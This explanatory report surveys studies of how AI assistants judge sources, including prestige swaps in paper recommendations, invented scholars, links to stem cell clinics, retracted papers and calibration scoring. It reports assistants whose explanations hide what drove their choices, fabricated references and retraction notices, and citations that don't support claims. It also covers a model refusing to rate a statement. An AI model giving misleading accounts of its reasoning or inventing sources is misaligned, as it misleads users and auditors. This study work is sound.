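| A | Swapped | Applied and Computational Engineering | 60 | 7 | 0.16 |
| B | Real | Applied and Computational Engineering | 60 | 7 | 0.16 |
| B | Swapped | NAACL | 767 | 167 | 0.91 |
| C | Real | EMNLP | 22 | 4 | 0.37 |
| C | Inflated | EMNLP | 110 | 77 | 0.74 |

NAACL and EMNLP are leading conferences on language processing. If a model recommends paper A with the real data and paper B after the swap, the change must be due to the prestige data or chance, because the papers' titles and abstracts stayed the same.

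Across all eight models, 39.2% of recommendations changed after the swap. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 changed its recommendations least often (22.4%), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (24.8%) and Gemini 3 Flash (26.9%). Rates for the five small open models ranged from 33.2% for Gemma 2 9B to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Some of these changes must be due to chance, because models give slightly random answers and Jinadu and colleagues never asked the same question twice with the same data. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) did repeat its questions, which were about choosing a doctor. Llama 3.1 8B gave its most common answer 92% of the time, so two runs would differ in roughly one case in seven. Mistral 7B did so only 73% of the time, so two runs would differ in more than a third of cases. If the models vary about as much when recommending papers, chance could explain most of the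 changes in Mistral's recommendations (49.7%) but only a minority of Llama's.

The totals are better evidence, since chance shouldn't favour one kind of paper. The prestigious papers' share of recommendations fell from 52% with their real data to 33% after the swap, while the obscure papers' share rose from 12% to 20%. Inflating a paper's data had much less effect. Models picked the inflated papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them slightly less often than chance. Exaggerating a citation count may therefore help an author little, at least with the better models.

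To find out which signals matter most, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot in which three small models chose between ten copies of the same title and abstract, each with different prestige data. They used the results to calculate the authority score in the table:

score = 0.35 × venue + 0.29 × median h-index + 0.19 × highest h-index + 0.14 × citations + 0.03 × affiliation

Each signal runs from 0 to 1 within its topic. Venue had the most influence and the authors' institutions had almost none. But the five signals together only weakly predicted the small models' choices, and larger models may weigh them differently.

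Jinadu and colleagues also gave the models a mild and a strong instruction to ignore prestige. The mild one was to disregard fame, institutions, h-indexes and citation counts. The strong one added venues to that list and told the models to judge only the abstract.

| Instruction | Explanations that mentioned prestige | Recommendations that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.2% |
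| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The mild instruction hardly changed the recommendations, but a developer who read only the explanations would conclude that it had removed more than half of the problem. It seemed to backfire in the three most capable models, where the average share of changed recommendations rose from 25% to 29%. The instruction may have failed partly because it left out venues, the strongest signal. As with the names of news outlets, hiding the prestige data is safer.

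### Reference lists and peer review

Models also favour highly cited papers when they have to suggest papers from memory. Andres Algaba and colleagues (2025) removed the references from papers at leading machine learning conferences and asked models to suggest the missing ones. The suggestions resembled the real reference lists but favoured highly cited work more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for each paper's age, venue, title length and number of authors.

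In *Prestige over merit* (2025), Anthony Howell and colleagues had models act as editors and reviewers, and varied the authors' names and institutions on the manuscripts. The models were more likely to reject a manuscript from a less prestigious institution, although they rated its quality about the same. In the physical sciences, the authors' apparent gender and ethnicity made almost no difference.

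This differs from the pilot, in which institutions hardly mattered. The reason may be that a new manuscript has no venue or citations yet, so the authors' institution is one of the few signs of prestige. Human reviewers respond to such signs too. Andrew Tomkins and colleagues (2017) showed the authors' names to some reviewers for a computer science conference and hid them from others. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from top universities and companies.

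### Naming scholars from memory

A model that names experts from memory can also invent them. For *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models for physics experts three times a day for a month. They checked the names against publication records from the American Physical Society and OpenAlex. Most of the names belonged to real scientists, but the models were less accurate when a request specified a field, a decade or a career stage.

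US-based scholars make up about 30% of the society's authors but received more than half of the recommendations. The models also named too many men and too many people whose names seemed White, and too few people whose names seemed Asian. They favoured highly cited scientists, which is reasonable when someone asks for the most influential physicists. But they also named senior scientists when asked for researchers early in their careers, which is harder to defend.

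In another task, the models had to find scientists similar to a given person. When that person was a little-known physicist, the models tended to suggest people whose names implied the same gender or ethnicity. They probably had little information about the physicist except the name.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in a sequel also called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, tested 22 models on similar tasks, again using the society's records. They measured how closely a list matched the make-up of the profession with the formula

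parity = 1 − ½ × Σ |share of the list − share of the profession|

which adds up the differences over all the groups. If women are 20% of physicists but 10% of a list, parity is 1 − ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.90.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez then tested three changes that a user or developer can make. Making the models' output more random produced different names but not a more varied set of people. Asking for a balance of men and women produced more varied lists, but a smaller share of the names belonged to real physicists, and accuracy fell furthest when the request was for women only. Web search, which they tested only on two Gemini models, made the names slightly more accurate at best and made the lists less varied. None of the three changes improved both accuracy and parity.

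The largest of these studies, the third *Whose Name Comes Up?* paper, covers six fields, from biology to sociology. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) sent 928,800 requests to 43 models and compared the answers with records of 6.7 million scholars from Semantic Scholar, supplemented by OpenAlex. They varied the language of the requests, the country and role they assigned to the model, and the kind of scholar they asked for.

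About 73% of the names matched a real scholar. The figure was 84% when the request mentioned Japan and 57% when it mentioned South Africa. Of the matched scholars, 93% were at the right career stage when the request was for senior professors, but only 57% when it was for junior ones. Models also kept to the requested field less well in longer lists. The country in the request substantially affected the mix of people named, but the choice of model had little effect.

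These figures are rough. A match means only that someone has that name, so an invented person with a common name can pass as real. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suspect that databases merge different Japanese researchers with similar names, which could explain why requests that mentioned Japan produced the most highly cited scholars. The Semantic Scholar records stop in 2019 and may leave out many junior researchers, so 57% may understate how well the models find them. The results on ethnicity are the weakest, because two people who guessed the ethnicity of 100 scholars from their names agreed on only 64.

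### Choosing between doctors

Gillani and Baig studied how models recommend doctors when they don't have to recall any from memory. They gave seven models, most of them small, descriptions of five invented family doctors and asked which one a patient should book. All the doctors were board-certified, but their names, fees, patient ratings and other details varied at random, so the researchers could measure how each detail affected the models' choices.

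A model that ignored the details would choose each doctor 20% of the time. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5 added 31.4 percentage points to this, and raising the fee from $90 to $190 subtracted 20.0. The better rating was therefore worth

31.4 / 20.0 × $100 ≈ $157

per visit. Having 28 years of experience instead of 8 added only 2.1 points, and belonging to a university hospital system had no clear effect. Patients' ratings may say more about a doctor's manner and waiting times than about medical skill, so the models were relying heavily on a doubtful sign of expertise. In a small trial with four Claude models, including Fable 5, the highest-rated doctors also did far better than the rest.

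The models slightly favoured women, by 2.5 points, and doctors with Hispanic, South Asian or Black names, by 1.3 to 2.9 points over doctors with White names. Barolo and colleagues found the opposite for physicists. The results may differ because a model naming physicists from memory depends on whom its training text mentions most, while a model choosing between these doctors had the same kind of information about each. The effect also varied in size between names meant to signal the same group, so some of it may come from particular names.

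Doctors listed last lost 6.2 points compared with those listed first, for no good reason. When explaining a choice, the models rarely mentioned the order of the list and almost never mentioned a doctor's gender or ethnicity.

### Whether prestige is evidence of merit

Defenders of these preferences can point out that prestige carries information. Specialists read the whole paper before a selective conference accepts it, while the models in Jinadu and colleagues' experiment saw only an abstract. A careful researcher with five minutes to assess ten abstracts would also look at the venue. On this view, a model that changes its recommendation after a swap is responding sensibly to false information.

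That is a fair defence if the user wants reliable work, but the models had to find the paper that best answered a question, and a famous venue doesn't make a paper more relevant. Venues are also a noisy sign of quality. In 2014, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same 166 submissions, and they disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

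The signals also overlap. A famous author is more likely to get a paper into a good venue, papers in good venues attract more citations, and citations raise the author's h-index. A model that adds up all of these may be counting one early success four times. Models can do somewhat better than this. Wu and colleagues asked models to distinguish biomedical papers that experts had recommended from other papers in the same journal issues, so GPT-5's modest success can't have come just from recognising good journals.

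A more serious objection is that recommendations affect the evidence they rely on. The sociologist Robert Merton (1968) called the tendency of well-known scientists to receive more credit for similar work the Matthew effect. Suppose two equally good papers have 60 and 40 citations, and new citations normally follow the same proportions. The leading paper would then keep about 60% of the total. Now suppose that half of all new citations come from people who ask an assistant, and that it always recommends the paper with more citations. Of the next 100 citations, the leading paper gets

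50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80

which brings its share of the total to 140 out of 200, or 70%. After another 100 citations its share is 75%, and it keeps rising although the paper is no better than its rival. An assistant that checked citation counts at that point would find strong support for its own earlier recommendations.

None of these audits measured whether assistants change what researchers cite. But Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) found this kind of feedback in an experiment where about 14,000 people could listen to and download unknown songs. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, the popular songs became more popular and it was harder to predict which songs would succeed. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. Prestige in science may similarly be good enough to rule out very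 weak work but poor for choosing between decent papers, which is what a single recommendation requires.

### Answering a request for "the leading experts"

A "leading" researcher could be the most cited, the most active in recent years or the best placed to answer a particular question. An assistant should say which meaning it has used. If a user wants the most cited researchers, the assistant can look up citation counts and label the list as ranked by citations. It shouldn't present the names it produces most readily as a judgement of merit.

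The assistant should find candidates in a scholarly database and confirm that each one exists, works in the field and has written something relevant. Espín-Noboa and Méndez recommend keeping these steps separate, so that someone can trace a mistake to the step that caused it. The list should be short, because models follow requests less closely as lists get longer. Searching recent papers separately can bring up junior researchers, and searching by country helps when the user needs someone nearby.

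For the parent asking about stem cells and autism, the most cited names in stem cell research would be of little use, since many of those scientists have never studied autism. A better answer might begin:

> These researchers led controlled trials of stem cells for autism. I checked each name against a published trial and listed the names alphabetically. People who run such trials often start out hopeful about the treatment, so I've added two child neurologists who have reviewed the evidence but don't work on stem cells. I searched only for papers in English, so I may have missed researchers elsewhere.

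## When assistants treat fringe or commercial sources as authorities

An assistant that can name the right researchers may still send a parent to a clinic. It can go wrong when searching for, weighing or describing sources, and the company that runs it can change the outcome at any of these points through the product's settings.

### Links to businesses that sell stem cells

Jeremy Snyder's team asked six chatbots questions such as "Are stem cells good for autism?" and similar questions about Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. The researchers ran the questions in London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto in case location mattered. Simon Fraser University reports that the 540 queries produced 5,025 links. Of these, 49.1% led to research institutions, 23.4% to businesses selling treatments, and only 3.7% to governments and other public institutions.

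The chatbots differed enormously:

| Chatbot | Share of links that led to businesses selling treatments |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

These six figures average about 20%, below the overall 23.4%, so the chatbots with higher shares of seller links must also have tended to give more links in total. All six got the same questions, so a high share of links to clinics isn't an unavoidable result of what is on the web.

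These figures cover links, not advice, so a chatbot could have linked to a clinic while warning people about clinics. Snyder complains that the chatbots presented information as settled fact, with a small link to a source that looked reputable.

About 17.3% of the links to businesses, or roughly 200, went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that has nothing to do with stem cells and that nobody had asked about. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in parents' searches. Such a page might be accurate, but its purpose is to bring in customers.

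Trusting institutions would have prevented most of this, because a search that favoured health agencies and universities would rarely return a clinic. Counting the pages that support a claim would have made it worse, because sellers have more reason than researchers to write them. An assistant can judge the evidence itself only if the search returns some trials. The easiest improvement may be to add a few words beside each link, such as "this company sells the treatment".

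Other audits suggest that the choice of assistant also affects source credibility on topics other than stem cells. Vykopal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, gave four assistants claims to check. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get into AI answers, 71.4% to 86.3% of the sources in their results were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. Facebook was among the ten most cited sites for most of the assistants, but not for Perplexity. Source credibility also depended on whether the user wrote as a fact-checker or as someone who already believed the claim, but it depended more on the choice of assistant.

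Some sources may have no human expert behind them. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four AI search engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-written text. It labelled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and the researchers couldn't retrieve 27.1% of the links. A page written by a model can also be correct, though one that only rewords other pages adds no independent support for their claims.

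Xu and Iqbal (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that the AI-written answers Google places above its search results cited sites that were more credible than the other results on the same page. They used 55,393 popular queries from March and April 2026. Nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear among the other results, so Google must choose sources for its AI answers partly by a method other than its usual ranking.

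### Fringe physics in fluent prose

A model can still discount a bad source after a search returns it. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when someone tells the model to trust such sources. Harry Collins, the sociologist who compared what insiders know with what outsiders can read, wrote it with two physicists and two computing specialists. They made two custom versions of ChatGPT, both running on GPT-5.1. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive for work outside the scientific mainstream, and told it to treat them as authoritative. They didn't retrain the model, and a new user could not have seen what they had done.

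One version covered gravitational waves, and the other covered the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism and that nobody has yet derived from a deeper theory. Physicists wrote the questions, and two experts scored each answer from 0 to 10. On the six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the fringe version averaged 1.4.

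The fringe answers were often wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice. When asked whether the LIGO observatory had detected gravitational waves, the fringe version answered yes, as a physicist would, but said the signals were vacuum waves, not distortions of spacetime. Both experts scored it 2. The other version claimed that the fine-structure constant could be calculated from the Madelung constant, which describes the electrical forces in a crystal. The specialists regard the match between the numbers as a coincidence and scored this answer 0. The authors who weren't physicists admitted they couldn't have told the good answers from the bad without help.

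The custom versions did what their instructions required, and ordinary ChatGPT did well without those instructions, so this doesn't show that ordinary assistants fall for fringe physics. Collins and colleagues call their work a demonstration and see no reason to think anyone will come across these versions. The work does show that readers can't judge an answer's sources by how well it is written. Checking credentials would have helped little, because viXra's authors are usually qualified scientists who know how to write a paper. Following the majority of physicists would have worked, unless the person setting up the assistant had told it to ignore them.

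The team's preliminary tests are more revealing about ordinary models. Collins asked several of them to write up an imaginary discovery by LIGO, a black hole of 1,000 solar masses circling a neutron star of 10. Only one or two pointed out that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 suns. None noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected such a pair. If the black hole isn't spinning, the waves from two objects with a combined mass of M suns reach a frequency of roughly 4,400/M cycles per second before the final plunge, which here is

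4,400 / 1,010 ≈ 4.4

and LIGO can detect very little below about 10.

The models seem to have accepted the user's premise without checking it. An assistant that judged the evidence would have compared the masses with known limits before answering. Collins's argument that outsiders miss what specialists say in conversation doesn't explain this failure, because the limit on a neutron star's mass is in textbooks and was almost certainly in the models' training data.

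### Papers that journals have withdrawn

AI models can fail to recognise retracted papers, even though these should be easier to handle than fringe ones because a journal has already announced that something is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended, but the models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They often explained that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, which is true of most retracted papers. When they did recognise a retracted article, the reasons they gave were often wrong.

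The models rarely made the opposite mistake of calling a sound article retracted. They did so in about one in 900 usable answers, though some of these included an invented retraction notice. Thelwall also asked the models to look for clear errors in the methods of ordinary published articles. Gemma 3 27B reported such errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal tested, so it can't use its own reading to work out which papers were withdrawn.

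The training data may explain part of this. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers used for training, for 38,422 retracted papers and estimated that it contained about a third of them. In 79% of the cases the researchers checked, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. But the public database OpenAlex correctly marked 392 of 397 retracted papers, so an assistant with web access can quickly look up whether a paper has been retracted.

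Many assistants evidently fail to account for retractions. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in the summer of 2025 on 15 retracted articles, including the ten most cited ever. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers, a summary of the article, and whether and why it had been retracted.

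| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct | Articles included in overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools are built for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that they rely on rarely updated databases. The scoring was strict, and an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. Still, a researcher who chose a specialist tool because it seemed safer would have done worse than one who used a general chatbot.

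In *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), MIT Technology Review reported that Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers in a June 2025 test. By August, after the company began using better retraction data, Consensus cited five.

Stem cell research has many retractions. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three models which study had reached the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and mentioned the retraction in just over 60% of those cases. Grok 3 did so 69 times and gave a warning in 46% of them. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it made up a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. Naming the retracted paper was the right response to these questions, but the models should always have included a warning.

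Models may also leave out a warning when the user asks about quality. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, 30 for each, and never mentioned the problem. The paper proposes that tests of AI research tools include a penalty:

score = 1 − (retracted papers used as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

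An answer that relied on one retracted paper among 20 citations would score 0.95, which looks excellent even though that paper might be the only trial cited. The score is therefore most useful on subjects where retractions are common.

In this case, the first view has a clear advantage over the others, because a retraction is an institution's judgement that an assistant can find without understanding the science. Counting citations would mislead the assistant, because the most famous retracted papers have thousands of them.

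### A disease that nobody has

A false paper does even more damage if no journal examined it, because no journal can retract it. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked) about bixonimania, an eye condition they had invented to test whether language models would filter out false information. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the lead author's name meant roughly "lying loser", the papers thanked a colleague at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that it was made up.

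By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told people whether their symptoms fitted. Some users had asked about the condition by name, but others had only described discoloured eyelids. The answers to the second group are more troubling because nothing in those users' questions suggested that the condition existed.

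The chatbots could have caught this with almost any reasonable rule. No medical body recognised the condition, no specialists agreed about it, and every source came from one team. A careful reader could have caught it from the acknowledgements alone. The chatbots apparently relied on the text's medical style, much as the models in Pradhan and Goley's experiments relied on the style of good statistics.

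Some scientists also cited the preprints in their own papers, presumably without reading them, so even an assistant that accepted only published research could have found the disease in a real article. The preprint server has since removed both papers, and bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page, so today's assistants can much more easily tell that it was invented. A fairer test would use an invented disease that nobody has exposed.

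### Links that don't support the sentence

An assistant can find a good source and weigh it sensibly, but still cite it for a claim it doesn't support. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, suggests checking that any cited source exists, supports the claim, and is adequate for what the reader wants to do.

Models still sometimes get references wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with the records in PubMed, the US database of medical papers, and found that 49.34% were correct in every detail. Many of the others still referred to real papers, since a small typing error counted as much as a wrong title. But even a correct reference could be to an irrelevant study, so fewer than half were both fully accurate and useful.

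Published figures seem to disagree on how often sources support the claims beside them. Xu and Iqbal split Google's AI answers into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them, usually because the pages did not mention the point. Oumi, an AI start-up, instead checked whole answers, using GPT-5 to judge whether each was correct and its own software to judge whether the links supported every sentence. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the links did not fully support 56% of the correct answers.

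Most of the gap comes from what each study counted. If an answer contains seven claims, and each has an 11% chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one lacks it is

1 − 0.89⁷ ≈ 0.56

or 56%. Real claims aren't independent in this way, and the two studies used different queries and different judges, so the exact match is a coincidence. But both results can be true. Most sentences in an AI answer have support, and a typical answer still contains one that doesn't.

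Oumi ran its test twice, in late 2025 and early 2026, before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The answers became more accurate, but the share of correct answers that their links didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The newer model may have learned more in training and used that knowledge to answer, alongside whatever links the search returned. This helps users who only want an answer but makes it harder for others to check it.

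Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) found that when GPT-4o answered medical questions with web search, the sources it cited did not support about 30% of its statements. The model is old, but medical answers often depend on details, such as a dose or an age group, that a cited page may not mention. Omissions can matter as much as unsupported claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) notes that an audit of Google's AI answers about pregnancy and baby care found that the vast majority lacked basic medical safeguards.

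An audit of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025 had a harsher result. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, researchers asked each chatbot ten questions in each of five categories, including stem cells, and judged half of the answers somewhat or highly problematic. The questions were designed to provoke mistakes, though, so this doesn't mean that half of the medical answers people ordinarily receive are problematic.

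*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest study of how assistants handle news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. Broadcasters compete with assistants for an audience, which gives them a reason to judge strictly, but they also reported some improvement since the BBC's first test earlier that year.

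Better sources wouldn't solve this problem. Xu and Iqbal found that the quality of a source and its support for the claim were largely unrelated, so an assistant can link to a national health agency for a claim the agency never made. Leaving users to judge for themselves doesn't help either if the linked pages lack the information they need. As part of judging the evidence, the assistant has to compare each sentence with the page it cites and delete or rewrite any sentence the page doesn't support.

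### The same model with different settings

Most of these studies name a model, such as GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3, as if it always behaved the same way. But people use a product, which combines a model with hidden instructions, a search tool, safety filters and software that may send different questions to different models. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) measured how much the product can matter.

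The researchers tested a statement based on the work of Frank Salter, a former Max Planck biologist whose ethnonationalist ideas are popular on the far right. The statement extends an accepted idea, that evolution can favour helping one's relatives, to whole ethnic groups, and treats migration as a genetic threat. Evolutionary biologists reject this step because people within an ethnic group differ genetically at least as much as the groups differ from each other. The researchers asked versions of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini to rate the statement's reliability from 0 to 100, on four occasions between October 2025 and February 2026. They also asked the models to rate a textbook statement about natural selection and a false one about parents passing on the muscles they build through exercise. Every model's average rating was at least 95 for the textbook statement and at most 5 for the false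 one.

The default Fast versions of Grok gave Salter's ideas scores of 70 to 75. Scarso and colleagues report scores of 15 to 40 for the other models, but their November results also include a 45 from a small Gemini model and about 50 from Fast versions of Grok that reasoned before answering. Other versions of Grok gave scores of 24 to 30, so the difference wasn't simply between companies.

The researchers also compared Grok's website with its API, the connection that programmers use to send questions straight to a model:

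| Date | Version | Average on the website | Average through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | Grok 4 | 33 (from 10 to 92) | 25 |
| 8–11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 71 | 25 |
| 23–24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 72 | 75 |
| 14–15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 75 |

The website's average more than doubled within two weeks in the autumn, while the API's didn't move. On 7 November, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, reposted a claim that the company had updated Grok's hidden instructions, but the researchers found no official explanation. The website may instead have started passing questions to a Fast version, since 71 is almost exactly what those versions scored through the API. xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's hidden instructions, after an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Publishing them would help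 outsiders only if they also knew which model was answering.

By February, 13 of the website's 15 answers were 0 and the other two were 40 and 42. Scarso and colleagues interpreted the zeros as a breakdown, partly because the answers came without reasons. But their instructions had ruled out explanations for every model, and the website's rating of the textbook statement was still correct. A deliberate restriction on this subject would explain the results at least as well.

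Other companies' products varied too. In February, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15 through the API and 36 on the website. In November, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the statement all 15 times on the website, but gave it 25 every time through the API. Later versions of Claude gave it 15 without refusing. Scarso and colleagues think refusing is the most defensible response and regret that it disappeared. That is debatable, because users can learn what biologists think from a low score but not from a refusal. A short explanation of where the argument goes wrong would be better than either.

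The study used one statement on one subject, and a number is a crude summary of a passage that mixes accepted science with unsupported claims. Ranking the companies by this study would be a mistake. Grok, which did worst here, linked to the fewest clinics in Snyder's study.

An assistant that followed the majority of evolutionary biologists would have given a low score, while one that relied on Salter's credentials might have given a higher one. But no rule about whom to trust protects users if a company can change how the product applies it overnight. Auditors therefore need to test the version the public uses, record the date and settings, and repeat the test after updates. In February 2026, researchers who tested Grok 4.1 Fast only through its API would have reported a score of 75, while most people who asked the website the same question would have seen a 0.

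## Testing whether a model's trust in sources is deserved

A score of 75 for Salter's ideas is plainly too high, but one bad score doesn't show whether a model generally trusts sources too much. To learn that, an auditor has to collect many claims, record how much confidence the model assigns to each one on a source's word, and find out which claims are true, which is by far the hardest part.

### Scoring a model's confidence

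A model's trust in sources is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the sources are right. If a model is 80% confident in a set of claims because sources made them, about 80% of those claims should be true. If only 60% are, the model trusts those sources too much, and if 95% are, it trusts them too little.

The usual way to score this is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

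where p is the model's confidence in a claim, y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and n is the number of claims. Lower is better. Suppose a clinic makes five claims and two models rate them:

| Clinic's claim | True? | Cautious model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cells come from umbilical cords | Yes | 80% | 95% |
| ClinicalTrials.gov lists the treatment | Yes | 70% | 95% |
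| Duke University has tested cord blood on autistic children | Yes | 70% | 95% |
| The FDA has approved the treatment for autism | No | 30% | 5% |
| Duke's largest trial found a clear overall benefit | No | 60% | 95% |

Their scores are

cautious: (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.6²) / 5 ≈ 0.13

overconfident: (4 × 0.05² + 0.95²) / 5 ≈ 0.18

Both models favor the right answer on four claims and the wrong answer on the fifth, so they would tie on a simple count of right answers. The overconfident model scores worse because it was nearly certain about the claim it got wrong.

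This rule penalizes a model for exaggerating its confidence. A model that is really 80% sure of a claim can expect a score of 0.16 if it says so and 0.18 if it says 95%, and lower scores are better. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". This is one reason ffrench-Constant and a growing number of other researchers prefer the Brier score to measures that sort answers into bands of confidence.

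*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) used it to score 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses at random and admits to being 25% sure would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. The questions tested how well models judge their own answers, so a good score doesn't show that a model can judge how far to trust a clinic.

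Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always stating its average accuracy. Three of the clinic's five claims are true, so a model that gave every claim 60% would be perfectly calibrated and of no use to the parent. The Brier score does penalise this. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, the score has three parts:

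Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base rate term

Resolution measures how well the model separates true claims from false ones. The base rate term depends only on the share of claims that are true, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The model that assigns every claim a 60% probability has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.24, which is worse than the overconfident model's.

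Matta and colleagues also warn that a model can be well calibrated across a whole test but badly calibrated on part of it. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each claim from regulators and clinics, and twice as many of the claims come from regulators. If 95% of the regulators' claims and 50% of the clinics' claims are true, then 80% of all the claims are true. The model looks calibrated, although it trusts regulators too little and clinics far too much. An auditor should therefore report results separately for each kind of source.

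### Four answer keys

Every one of these scores needs an answer key. Auditors can use professional ratings of outlets, surveys of experts, questions that events later resolved, or records of retractions. The belief that hormone pills protect women's hearts, which a large trial contradicted in 2002, shows how much the choice matters:

| Answer key | What it records | What it would have indicated in 2001 |
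|---|---|---|
| Professional ratings | How carefully an outlet works | Trust the claim, since leading journals had published studies supporting it |
| Expert surveys | What specialists believe | Probably trust the claim |
| Questions later resolved | What happened | Nothing until 2002, then reject the claim |
| Retraction records | Which papers journals have withdrawn | No objection, since journals had not retracted the studies |

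Professional ratings are convenient because they cover thousands of news sites. But they rate outlets rather than claims, and they partly measure editorial practices as well as accuracy. NewsGuard, for example, scores sites out of 100. According to *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024), 22 of these points are for not repeatedly publishing false content. The rest include points for correcting errors (12.5), avoiding deceptive headlines (10), and disclosing ownership and financing (7.5). In principle, a site that repeatedly published false content but met every other criterion could score 78.

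A survey of specialists is the right answer key for testing whether a model knows what specialists think, but a risky one for testing whether it knows what is true. In the early 1980s, a model scored against such a survey would have lost marks for believing that bacteria cause ulcers. Retraction records identify some bad papers, but they are not evidence that the rest are sound.

Resolved questions offer the closest check against the truth, but they can take a long time to resolve and aren't a fair sample, since a trial can only settle a question if someone pays for it. A model may also have read the result in training, so the auditor needs questions that were resolved after the training data ended.

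An answer key based on prestige can rank the worse of two models higher. Suppose there are 100 claims, half from famous sources and half from obscure ones. The famous sources are right 80% of the time and the obscure ones 40%. One model accepts every claim from a famous source and rejects the rest. The other reads the evidence and is right 90% of the time, whoever made the claim.

| Model | Agreement with a key that trusts famous sources | Agreement with the truth |
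|---|---|---|
| Goes by the name | 100% | 70% |
| Reads the evidence | 66% | 90% |

An auditor with only the prestige key would recommend the worse model.

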